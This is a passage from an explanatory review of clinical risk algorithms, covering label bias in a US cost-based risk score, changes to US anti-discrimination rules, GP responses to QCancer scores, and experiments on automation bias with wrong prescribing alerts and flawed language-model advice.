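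After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which they did not name. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the inputs and the training process but replacing the cost label with an index that combined cost and health. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

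Some of that improvement follows from the test's design, because a model trained partly on health should do better when judged by a measure of health. The result shows that a developer can correct label bias without new patient data or a new statistical method, but the test did not measure whether patients fared better. In 2019 the researchers and the company were planning to build broader measures of health into a later version, and the researchers were not paid for this work.

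### What the doctors corrected

Doctors could correct the scores, because the hospital asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who joined, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen by simulated rules.

| Who joins the programme | Share who are Black | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
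| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost in the whole sample | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness in the whole sample | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The second and third rules fill the same number of places at each score level as the hospital did. Picking at random would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and picking the sickest would have produced one that was 26.9% Black. The group actually enrolled was 19.2% Black, about a tenth of the way from the first figure to the second. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even this may overstate the correction. The difference from random choice is about 12 enrolments out of 1,300, which chance could easily explain (reported P =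 0.83).

The last column shows that the patients who joined had no more chronic conditions than patients picked at random from those with the same scores would have had, although the records contained enough information to find a group with nearly twice as many.

However, enrolment depended on other people's decisions as well as doctors', and on which practice a patient attended, whether she lived in a nursing home and whether her insurance was continuous. More than half of those above the 97th percentile did not join, even though the hospital had identified them automatically. The figures therefore reflect the whole enrolment process and cannot show whether doctors deferred to the score, had too little time or met administrative obstacles.

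A doctor would have struggled to detect the bias in any case. A high score looks correct for both a Black patient with five chronic conditions and a White patient with four, so the error appears only when someone compares many patients with the same score. The doctor with 2,000 patients would have 60 above the 97th percentile, of whom 11 would be Black and 49 White if they matched the hospital's proportions. If the number of conditions per patient has a standard deviation of 2.5, chance alone would produce a gap of one condition or more between two equally ill groups of this size nearly a quarter of the time, so the doctor could not have trusted the comparison.

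Any doctor could have asked what the score predicted, though. Learning that it predicted next year's spending, not need for care, would have given them a reason to look again at patients who were ill but had used few services.

### Which label is right

The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was defensible. Health systems pay for these programmes partly to save money, and it is reasonable to think that the patients with the highest future costs offer the largest savings. The choice was also normal, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

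Obermeyer and colleagues reply that care management works mainly by preventing sudden deterioration that puts people in hospital, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. If so, even a payer interested only in money should predict avoidable cost rather than total cost. The avoidable-cost model also selected more Black patients than the total-cost model.

It is less clear that anyone can measure need. A count of chronic conditions gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure. Like cost, it can also miss illnesses such as undiagnosed diabetes in patients who rarely see a doctor. If Black patients had less access to care, the count probably missed more of their illness, and the true gap would be wider than the reported one. The test results support the finding because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although someone had to order the tests.

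The sickest patients may also not be the ones who benefit most from extra support. Health systems assume they are, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge, but in the PRISM trial in Wales, GPs often had little to offer the patients at the top of the risk list. Finding out who benefits would require a trial. A model trained to predict illness gives places to sicker people, which is fairer but may not prevent more harm.

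*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits this algorithm to examine how the choice of risk factors affects who gets selected. Adding risk factors does not always help when the label is flawed. Suppose two equally ill patients live at different distances from a specialist clinic, and the nearer one uses it more. Adding distance to a cost model improves its cost predictions but moves the patient who gets less care further down the list.

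*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites later studies in which models for deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for poorer patients. This is a different fault from label bias, because these models were less accurate at predicting the outcome they were built to predict. The paper also notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use, so a hospital must choose its own definition of bias before an audit.

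### The US federal rule

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule against discrimination in health care under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. One provision, § 92.210 (Federal Register, 2024), deals with "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* that the term covers software that helps determine eligibility for care, and even paper flowcharts for triage. It would therefore also cover a score that helps select patients for extra support.

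The duty falls on the organisations that use the tools. They must make "reasonable efforts" to identify where they use them, and had to comply by 1 May 2025. Around that time, the American College of Radiology reported doubts about enforcement because HHS had removed several online compliance guides and was reorganising.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider rule that concerned gender identity. The court's list of those parts, reproduced in the Federal Register (2026), does not include § 92.210, and the provisions not listed remain in force. In June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against discrimination by race, age and disability.

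A second change may matter more for cases like this one because it concerns disparate impact, in which a neutral policy falls more heavily on one group without any evident intent. American law distinguishes this from intentional discrimination. The cost algorithm is a clear example of disparate impact, since it did not use race and its developers had an ordinary commercial reason for predicting cost. On 23 July 2026 HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability in its regulations under Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the new rule took effect immediately and without public consultation. The Justice Department had ended disparate-impact liability in its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. Patients cannot easily bring such claims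 themselves. The National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals may not sue under the Justice Department's disparate-impact regulations.

Title VI and section 1557 are separate laws, so § 92.210 can remain in place. How well it protects against label bias depends on whether section 1557 still treats unintended effects as racial discrimination. If it does not, a hospital could use a cost-based score like this one without breaking the rule, as long as it did not intend to disadvantage anyone.

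Hospitals may also find it harder to learn what a tool predicts. According to Pechette's *HTI-5* (2026), HHS proposed in December 2025 to drop the requirement for "model cards", which tell buyers how developers built and tested a decision-support algorithm. California's attorney general objected, citing the 2019 study and arguing that health providers need the cards to meet their duties under anti-discrimination law (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency and Bias Protections*).

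### Models trained on emergency admissions

British tools such as PRISM and SPARRA predict emergency admissions instead of cost, so the American result does not apply to them directly. But admissions, like costs, reflect the care people receive, and one person can be admitted more often than another who is equally ill because they call an ambulance more readily or have no relative who can look after them at home.

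The direction of any bias is hard to guess. Trouble getting GP appointments could raise a patient's score by leading to more hospital stays, while distrust of hospitals could lower it by keeping the patient at home until very ill. In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, about 44% more hospital stays and about 84% more emergency department visits. A label based on hospital stays would therefore have somewhat understated the difference in illness between the groups, and one based on emergency visits would have overstated it. Free NHS care removes one barrier to treatment, but others can remain, as they did for the insured Americans in the study.

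To test a British model for this problem, researchers would need to take patients with the same score and compare their health by some other measure, such as the blood pressure and HbA1c results that practices already hold. Deaths would be a useful further check, since officials register them whether or not the person had been using the NHS. Comparing predicted with recorded admissions in each ethnic group or deprived area would not be enough, because the cost algorithm passed the equivalent test.

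## QCancer: how GPs respond when a score disagrees with them

The American hospital's records could not show how much weight doctors gave the algorithm's score, because so much else affected who joined the programme. Researchers can isolate the score's effect in an experiment by asking doctors for a judgement before and after showing them a score. A team at Imperial College London did this with two groups of GPs, using QCancer, a model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. On average, GPs in the first group moved their risk estimates slightly more than halfway towards the score, but they seldom reversed a referral decision. They were also less willing to drop a referral after a low score than to make one after a high score.

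### The chance of cancer today

QCancer estimates the probability that a patient has an undiagnosed cancer. For colorectal (bowel) cancer, its inputs include age, smoking, alcohol, family history, and symptoms and signs such as rectal bleeding, weight loss and anaemia. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) reports that its developers used the records of 2.5 million UK patients. When researchers tested it on other patients, a patient with bowel cancer scored higher than one without it about 90% of the time.

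QCancer is for patients who have come in with symptoms and may already be ill, unlike ten-year forecasts such as QRISK3. *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* (Brigden, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes another ten-year forecast, CanPredict, for oesophageal cancer. Its developers estimate that the quarter of patients with the highest scores would include 76% of those who go on to develop the disease. A practice could use such a forecast to offer tests to people who feel well, and a month's delay would matter little.

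Current risk can also change much faster than ten-year risk. The Risk Assessment Tools (RATs), a rival set of scores from the University of Exeter, put the risk of lung cancer at 2.4% for a patient who coughs up blood, according to CanTest's *What is the clinical-effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of embedded risk-of-cancer assessment*. The risk is 9.2% if the patient has also lost weight, and 17% if the patient comes back still coughing up blood.

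GPs in England can refer patients with suspected cancer on an urgent pathway, long known as the "two-week wait" because specialists aimed to see patients within two weeks. NICE set the threshold for urgent referral at a 3% risk of cancer.

Many GPs may not know the 3% threshold. Kostopoulou and her co-authors explain that the NICE guideline gives GPs rules based on symptoms and age, without stating a percentage. Of the 94 GPs who wrote comments at the end of their study, four mentioned the threshold. A GP can therefore follow the guideline without calculating a risk, and the guideline and QCancer may sometimes lead to different decisions for the same patient.

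### Twenty patients, judged twice

Kostopoulou and colleagues recruited 157 GPs, seven of them trainees, from 124 English practices in the summer of 2020. Each GP read 20 vignettes, or short descriptions of invented patients, in two online sessions at least a day apart. All the patients had symptoms that could indicate bowel cancer, and their QCancer scores ranged from 0.6% to 57%.

For each patient vignette, GPs estimated how many of 100 similar people would have bowel cancer and rated how likely they were to refer the patient urgently, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely). They then saw the same vignette with a QCancer score, without being told which algorithm had produced it, and answered again. GPs who wanted to keep their original answers had to retype them, so keeping an answer took as much effort as changing it.

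The GPs gave 3,140 pairs of answers. Their first estimate was higher than the score in 70% of cases, lower in 23% and identical in 7%. After seeing the score, they moved their estimates towards it by an average of ten percentage points. Their referral rating changed in 808 cases (26%), usually by a small amount. They switched from being likely to refer to being unlikely, or the reverse, in only 95 cases (3%).

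GPs' referral decisions matched the 3% threshold more often after they saw the QCancer score. The researchers called a decision appropriate if the GP was likely to refer a patient with a score of 3% or more, or unlikely to refer one with a lower score. By this test, 63.1% of decisions were appropriate before the GPs saw the score and 68.4% afterwards. After allowing for differences between GPs and between vignettes, the odds ratio for an appropriate decision was 1.45 (confidence interval 1.27 to 1.65).

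An answer of "uncertain" counted as inappropriate, so a GP could improve by moving from uncertainty to the appropriate decision. GPs made 165 more appropriate decisions after seeing the score than before, and 106 of these came from cases in which the GP was uncertain either before or after seeing it. Most of the improvement therefore came from GPs resolving uncertainty rather than reversing a decision.

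GPs also seemed to learn from the scores. The average gap between their first estimate and the QCancer score was 17.3 percentage points in the first session and 15.7 in the second. Several GPs said they had learned how much particular symptoms mattered, and the researchers suggest using risk calculators in training. However, every GP saw the scores, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at putting risks into numbers.

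### How far GPs moved

In a companion paper on the same experiment, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, measured how far GPs shifted towards the score as a share of the distance they could have moved. Psychologists call this the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − score)

Suppose a GP puts a patient's risk at 20% and then sees a score of 4%. If she lowers her estimate to 12%, she has moved 8 of the 16 points towards the score, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she stayed at 20% and 1 if she adopted the 4%.

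On average, GPs moved 0.54 of the way from their first estimate to the score, which is high for this kind of research. In most earlier experiments, people given another person's advice moved much less than halfway, and in some only a fifth to a third of the way. But only 12% of the GPs' final estimates were close to the midpoint between their first estimate and the score. GPs ignored the score completely in 29% of cases and adopted it completely in 27%.

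Pálfi and her co-authors also tested whether GPs dismiss a score that is very different from their own estimate. The further the score was from the British GPs' first estimate, the more they changed it, although this effect weakened slightly as the gap grew. At a gap of 10 percentage points, each further point of disagreement added about 0.74 points to the change, compared with about 0.58 at a gap of 50. In an earlier study, by contrast, 15 Australian GPs held consultations with actors, and the experienced ones said they ignored QCancer when it conflicted with their judgement.

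Each GP gave a range around their estimate, and the more confident GPs, who gave a narrow range, changed their estimates less after seeing the score. Half of the GPs had read how the algorithm's developers built and tested it, and nine in ten of these said they would trust it. Compared with the other half, who were not given this information, there was no detectable difference in their estimates or referral decisions.

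The 27% rate of complete adoption therefore looks less reassuring, because many of these GPs accepted a number from a source they knew nothing about. The experiment contains possible signs of both under-reliance and over-reliance, and weight of advice alone is not enough to tell good use of a score from bad. The participants had volunteered for a study about algorithms, so GPs in general may be less willing to change their minds.

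### High scores and low scores

GPs were more willing to change their referral rating when the score was above their own estimate than when it was below. The odds of a change were almost three times as high (odds ratio 2.96). One GP commented that high scores could prompt a change of answer but that low ones had little effect.

Arithmetic explains part of this difference. Suppose two GPs both move their risk estimates exactly halfway towards the score and refer anyone they then put at 3% or more.

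| First estimate | Score | Final estimate, halfway between | Decision before and after | Weight of advice needed to change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5.5% | No referral, then referral | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2% | 11% | Referral both times | More than 0.94 |

Both GPs give the score the same weight, but only the one who saw a high score changes her decision. The threshold is so close to zero that a GP who starts well above it has to abandon almost all of her own estimate to get below it. This fits the experiment. When GPs became less inclined to refer, they had lowered their estimates from 22.6% to 7.6% on average, which is still well above the threshold. In other cases, a lower score gave no reason to change the decision. A GP who estimates 50% and sees a score of 30% should refer the patient either way.

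Even so, arithmetic does not explain how GPs responded when the score was below 3%, as it was for eight of the 20 vignettes. The published totals imply that, after seeing the score, GPs were still likely to refer these patients in at least a third of cases. For the 12 patients with scores above 3%, they were unlikely to refer in at most a tenth of cases.

A GP who refers a patient with a score of 1% may not believe the score, or may believe it and think a 1% risk of cancer justifies referral. Disregarding an accurate score is under-reliance, but preferring a lower threshold than NICE's is a judgement about how bad it is to miss a cancer. The 2022 experiment could not separate these two explanations.

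### Views on missed cancers and over-referral

The team explored those judgements in a later experiment with 200 GPs who had not taken part in the first one (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025, *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*). Each GP judged nine patients: three with QCancer scores of 1% to 2%, three with 5% to 9% and three with 21% to 40%. This time, GPs described the risk as negligible, low, medium or high instead of giving a number. They again answered before and after seeing the score, and their answers changed in a similar way to those in the first experiment.

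| | 2022 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPs and vignettes | 157 GPs, 20 vignettes | 200 GPs, 9 vignettes |
| Referral rating unchanged after the score | 74% | 75% |
| Appropriate decisions, before and after | 63.1%, 68.4% | 68.7%, 74.7% |
| Odds ratio for an appropriate decision | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| Appropriate decisions without "uncertain" answers, before and after | 75.2%, 77.5% | 84.6%, 86.5% |

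In the 2025 experiment, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance when the "uncertain" answers were excluded (P = 0.058). When GPs changed their referral rating, they moved away from referral 268 times and towards it 176 times, so low scores had some effect. After seeing a score of 1% or 2%, GPs were still likely to refer in somewhere between 15% and 34% of cases, according to the same kind of calculation from the published totals.

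After the vignettes, GPs rated the benefits and harms that urgent referral at each level of risk would have for the patient, for the NHS or society, and for themselves or their practice. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how bad it would be to miss a cancer and how bad it would be to refer someone unnecessarily.

GPs who saw more benefit to patients were more likely to refer. Each step up the four-level benefit scale was associated with a rise of 0.30 on the five-point referral scale. GPs were also more likely to refer if they saw more benefit to the NHS or society (0.18), and less likely if they saw more harm to the NHS (−0.14) or to patients (−0.09). Seeing the score did not detectably weaken these links.

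These figures partly reflect how ill the GP thought the patient was. The researchers matched each referral decision to the benefits the GP had given for that level of risk, and GPs saw more benefit in referring patients at higher risk. Once the researchers allowed for the GP's own judgement of risk, the figure for patient benefit halved to 0.15. GPs also answered the questions about values after making their decisions, so some may have given answers that justified those decisions.

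Almost all the GPs rated missing a cancer as worse than making an unnecessary referral, by a median of 65 points out of 100. Those with a larger difference between the two ratings referred more, but the effect was modest. A 50-point larger difference was associated with a score about 0.2 higher on the five-point referral scale.

The researchers also asked GPs how many patients without cancer they would accept referring to find one with it. The median answer was 33, a risk of 1 in 34, or 2.9%, which is almost exactly NICE's threshold. But 17% of GPs would accept 90 or more, a risk of about 1.1% or less. A GP with that view could trust a score of 1.5% completely and still refer. The comparison is rough, because GPs may have been thinking of the average patient they refer, who has a higher risk than a patient at the threshold. Their answers also did not predict their referral decisions, perhaps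 because doctors don't usually think about referral as an exact ratio.

Earlier work by the same team suggests that willingness to refer is a lasting trait. The team gave 165 GPs two sets of vignettes about a year apart, one about possible bowel cancer and the other about possible cancers of the upper digestive tract. GPs inclined to refer for one type tended to be inclined to refer for the other. The team found no such link for GPs' ability to pick out the right patients.

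### Sound caution or self-protection

GPs have good reasons to refer some patients despite a low score. A missed cancer can be fatal, and a low bowel cancer score leaves the cause of a patient's bleeding unexplained. Kostopoulou and her colleagues also cite a national study in which greater use of the urgent pathway was associated with lower mortality and fewer late diagnoses, though the study was not a trial.

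However, unnecessary referrals can do harm that the GP may not see. Of 1,000 patients with an accurate score of 1%, 990 do not have the cancer. If GPs refer all 1,000, many will go through unpleasant tests, and other patients, including some with cancer, may wait longer for theirs.

A GP might also refer to avoid blame. The 2025 experiment offers little support for this, because the benefits and harms GPs saw for themselves or their practice did not predict whether they referred. But the patients were invented, so GPs faced no risk of a complaint or lawsuit, and they may not have wanted to admit to self-interest in a questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge that such pressures could matter more in everyday practice. *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* (Burns, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) reports that some GPs interviewed about another cancer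 tool they had used saw it as armour, protecting both doctor and patient from a missed diagnosis.

### When the score is also the standard

Neither vignette experiment can show what happens when QCancer is wrong. The patients are invented, so there is no diagnosis to check, and the researchers used QCancer to decide which referrals were appropriate. A GP who moves to the same side of the 3% threshold as QCancer is therefore always counted as improving.

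Suppose a man's risk is 5%, but the software fails to read the code for his anaemia and gives him a score of 2%. His GP plans to refer him, sees the score and decides against it. If the researchers used that score as their standard, they would count her change of mind as an improvement, although he has lost a referral he needed. The QRISK2 fault shows that such errors happen.

The design also limits what can be concluded from the weight of advice. Pálfi and her co-authors argue that GPs would have done best with a weight close to 1, which means almost replacing their own estimate with QCancer's. That is reasonable for the vignettes, which contained no relevant medical information beyond what QCancer uses. In a real consultation, the GP may know that the patient had a normal colonoscopy last month or has become visibly thinner since the last visit, and may be right to set the score aside for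 such a reason. Researchers have to give doctors deliberately wrong advice to find out whether they can recognise a bad score.

### Cancer risk tools in real practices

The most common form of under-reliance may be never opening the tool. *Cancer risk tools underused in general practice, research shows* (Medical Xpress, 2019) reported on a survey of 476 GPs at 277 UK practices. Only a third of the practices had cancer risk tools available. Of the 157 GPs in the 2022 experiment, 47 said their practice's software included one, and only 28 ever used it. Yet Brigden and colleagues describe the tools as built into most GP computer systems, so some GPs may have one without knowing it.

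Earlier studies of whether the tools help patients had mixed results. Kostopoulou and her colleagues cite one in which practices ordered more investigations and diagnosed more cancers after receiving the RATs. They also cite a randomised trial of educational materials, including the RATs, that found no effect on time to diagnosis. Another group ran a small randomised trial of a tool for stomach and oesophageal cancers (*Electronic clinical decision support tool for assessing stomach symptoms in primary care*), but this was a feasibility study, meant to test whether a larger trial would be practical.

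The largest trial is ERICA, which the University of Exeter began in 2019. ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), the trial's public registry entry, describes a plan to randomly assign 530 English practices to usual care or to electronic versions of the RATs for six cancers. The software shows an alert when a patient's coded symptoms and test results put the risk of any of these cancers at 2% or more. This threshold is below NICE's 3% so that GPs can ask about further symptoms. GPs can also enter symptoms themselves and recalculate the risk.

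The main outcome is the share of these six cancers that doctors diagnose at stage 1 or 2, when a cure is likely. This share can rise even if the number of late diagnoses doesn't fall. Suppose doctors diagnose 54 of 100 cancers early, close to the national figure when the trial began. If the alerts lead them to find ten more slow-growing early cancers, the share rises to 58%, although there are still 46 late ones. The researchers therefore also planned to compare survival and the numbers of cancers and urgent referrals. The tools could also help some patients without changing the overall result much, because the comparison covers everyone diagnosed with one of the six cancers, including people whose GP never saw an alert.

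Burns and colleagues interviewed 18 GPs from practices that had the ERICA tools. The GPs liked having a safeguard, but many alerts concerned patients who were already having tests or whose symptoms had a more likely explanation. One GP expected to notice the alerts less over time.

The GPs also said they were most likely to code a symptom if they already thought it was important, so an alert often flagged a cancer they were already considering. The alerts may be least useful for patients whose symptoms a GP has underestimated, for example when diarrhoea seemed too trivial to code. This problem could not arise in the vignette experiments, because the researchers had entered every relevant symptom into QCancer.

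Experience does little to help GPs judge the alerts. Among patients with a 2% risk, 49 out of 50 do not have the cancer, so a GP can dismiss many alerts in a row without missing a case. A GP who refers these patients also cannot tell from a few negative results whether the scores are too high.

The ERICA trial has finished, and its researchers planned to publish the results in December 2025. The ISRCTN registry still listed no results in February 2026, so the trial has not yet provided evidence that the alerts lead to earlier diagnosis.

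Queen Mary University of London's *New algorithms can help GPs* describes two successors to QCancer, published in 2025 and built with the records of more than 7.4 million adults in England. They add the results of seven routine blood tests to symptoms and medical history, and the university says they are much more sensitive than existing models. Better sensitivity would help only if GPs used the scores and acted on them.

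Researchers in the STRIDE-RCT trial will assess how well new blood tests for cancer work alongside GPs' judgement. The trial will include more than 20,000 patients aged 45 and over with abdominal symptoms, at 200 or more practices in England, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier*. A GP who is worried about a patient despite a negative result will face the same choice as one who sees a low QCancer score.

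## Experiments in which doctors followed wrong computer advice

The QCancer experiments could not show whether GPs would notice a bad score. In other experiments, researchers knowingly gave doctors and medical students some wrong advice. Good advice often led participants to correct mistakes, and average accuracy sometimes improved even when some of the advice was bad. But participants were poor at telling good advice from bad, and some abandoned a right answer for a wrong one.

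### Twenty-six GPs and a faulty adviser

Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), tested 26 NHS GPs with a simulated prescribing adviser. Each GP wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients. After writing each prescription, the GP saw the software's recommendation and could change the prescription, but could not reread the case. The software's recommendations were wrong 30% of the time, with right and wrong ones in random order.

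| Before advice | After advice | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 | 45.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 68 | 13.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 27 | 5.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 | 36.5% |

The GPs prescribed correctly in 50.4% of the 520 cases before seeing the advice and in 58.3% after. They corrected 68 wrong prescriptions but changed 27 from right to wrong, a net gain of 41. Fifteen of the 26 GPs changed at least one prescription from right to wrong.

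The figure of 5.2% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it is a share of all cases and most came with right advice. Only 156 came with wrong advice, and in some of those the GP's first answer was already wrong. If the GPs started out right as often in those 156 cases as they did overall, they had about 79 right answers before seeing the advice and changed 34% of them to wrong ones. By the same reasoning, right advice led them to correct about 38% of their wrong answers. On these estimates, they followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. Goddard's own test also found no sign that they could tell the two apart better than chance.

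Whether such a tool helps depends on how often it is right and how often the doctor would have been right without it. The next table applies the 38% and 34% figures to 1,000 decisions by two hypothetical doctors.

| Doctor right without advice | Software right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 133 | 51 | +82 |
| 50% | 95% | 181 | 9 | +172 |
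| 90% | 70% | 27 | 92 | −65 |
| 90% | 95% | 36 | 15 | +21 |

Software that is right 70% of the time helps weaker doctors but harms stronger ones, because they make few mistakes for it to correct and its wrong advice can lead them to change many right answers. The harm would probably be smaller in practice, because doctors who are sure of an answer are less likely to change it.

The GPs were less confident in the answers they went on to change, averaging 3.76 on a six-point scale, than in the answers they kept, which averaged 4.5. Seeing the advice raised their average confidence slightly, from 4.36 to 4.54, although about four in ten of their final prescriptions were wrong.

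Trust also mattered, but only trust in this particular software. The 18 GPs who said they trusted it had changed more answers than the eight who distrusted it. They also seemed to change more right answers to wrong ones, though that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). Goddard asked about trust at the end, so GPs may have reported more trust because they had often taken the advice. Four GPs called the advice unreliable, but all four had changed some answers, whether to follow it or for other reasons, and two had changed right answers to wrong ones.

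GPs with fewer years of clinical experience changed more answers. They also changed more right answers to wrong ones, but again the difference could be chance (P = 0.07). Experienced GPs prescribed no more accurately than the others. Harder cases lowered the GPs' accuracy and confidence but did not detectably increase the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones. GPs have fewer right answers to lose in hard cases, though, so difficulty could still make them more likely to abandon a right one.

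With only 27 spoiled answers to analyse, the experiment could have missed all but large differences between groups. It also did not test GPs under time pressure, the condition most like a busy surgery. Goddard had planned to make some GPs work against the clock, but dropped the idea because so few took part, even after invitations went to about 3,000 people on a mailing list.

### The pooled estimate

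Before the experiment, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) searched 13,821 papers and found 74 relevant studies, many from aviation. The thesis pools four healthcare experiments that compared people who had wrong computer output with people who had none. Those with wrong output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those with none. The pooled relative risk was 1.26 (confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong output made a wrong decision 26% more likely.

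Three of the four experiments concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten drug orders, a rather different task from weighing advice. The 26% is better read as evidence that wrong output does harm than as an estimate for a GP's risk calculator.

Like the GP experiment, four other studies in the review recorded people's answers before and after they consulted a computer. People changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the GPs. In one of these studies, this happened in 7% of cases even though the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, so the overall improvement does not show the new errors.

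### Missing alerts and false alerts

Prescribing software usually gives advice through alerts, which appear only when it detects a problem. False alerts can lead to commission errors, and missing alerts to omission errors. Lyell and colleagues tested for both kinds of error with 120 medical students in Australia who were in the last two years of their degrees.

Each student worked through nine invented patients, each with a list of drugs to prescribe. One drug on every list was dangerous for that patient, and the student was supposed to leave it out. For three patients, the alerts were switched off. For another three, the software gave a correct alert about the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert about a safe one. Students could look up any drug in a reference built into the software, and the researchers had told them that the alerts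 were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

| Alerts | Students prescribed the dangerous drug | Students withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

With wrong alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 29 more of every 100 cases than with no alerts, and withheld the safe one in 57 more. They made these errors even though they had been told to double-check.

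A mostly reliable system would still be worth having. Suppose 100 prescriptions are dangerous and the software catches 95 of them. At the rates in the table, students would let about 12 through, compared with 49 without alerts. Those 12 would include about four of the five that the software missed. This assumes that people stay as watchful with a reliable system as they were with this one. Lyell and colleagues warn that they may not, because earlier research found that highly accurate automation makes people more likely to miss its failures.

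Interruptions and longer drug lists made no difference to these errors. The interruptions were mild, since a half-finished order stayed on the screen and no other patient was waiting. The longer lists may not have made the task harder, because students without alerts missed the dangerous drug about as often with three drugs to prescribe as with eight.

Students sometimes rejected correct advice as well as following wrong advice. They overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of cases, often explaining that the patient needed treatment for the condition or normally took that medicine.

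### Why people check less

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the software's log of every reference page the students opened to find out who had checked. They left out the interrupted cases.

| Alerts | Students opened the page on the dangerous drug | Missed the danger after opening it | Missed the danger without opening it |
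|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Wrong (no alert on this drug) | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

With correct alerts, students looked up the dangerous drug about as often as with no alerts. When the alerts were on but the dangerous drug did not trigger one, only 15.4% looked it up. Students seem to have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the drug was safe. When they did open the reference, they also spent less of their time on its pages if they had alerts (34% with no alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones).

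This suggests that automation bias works partly by leading people to skip checks they would otherwise have made. Skipping them saves time if the output is right, but if it is wrong, those checks would have revealed the error.

Fewer look-ups explain only part of the increase in errors. If a missing alert had only changed how often students opened the page, the share who missed the danger would have risen from 47% without alerts to about 54%. It rose to 77%, mostly because students did worse whether or not they opened the page. Nearly half of those who opened it still prescribed the drug, an example of "looking but not seeing". False alerts had a similar effect, and 45.9% of students who opened the page contradicting a false alert still followed the alert.

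The students seem to have thought less about the drugs as well as looking fewer of them up. An earlier analysis of the same experiment supports this, as it found that students who missed a danger had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught it. If they had simply been overwhelmed, one would expect their load to have been higher.

The effect of alerts on checking is well supported, because every student worked with and without them. The benefit of checking is less certain, because students chose when to look a drug up rather than being assigned to do so at random. A student who already suspected a drug was more likely to look it up and would probably have caught more errors anyway. Lyell and colleagues nevertheless think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors.

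### Wrong advice from language models

An alert is a short warning, but a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can write a full argument for a diagnosis. Fluent, confident writing might make a wrong answer more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were unaltered for half the doctors, while for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors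 into three of the six.

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

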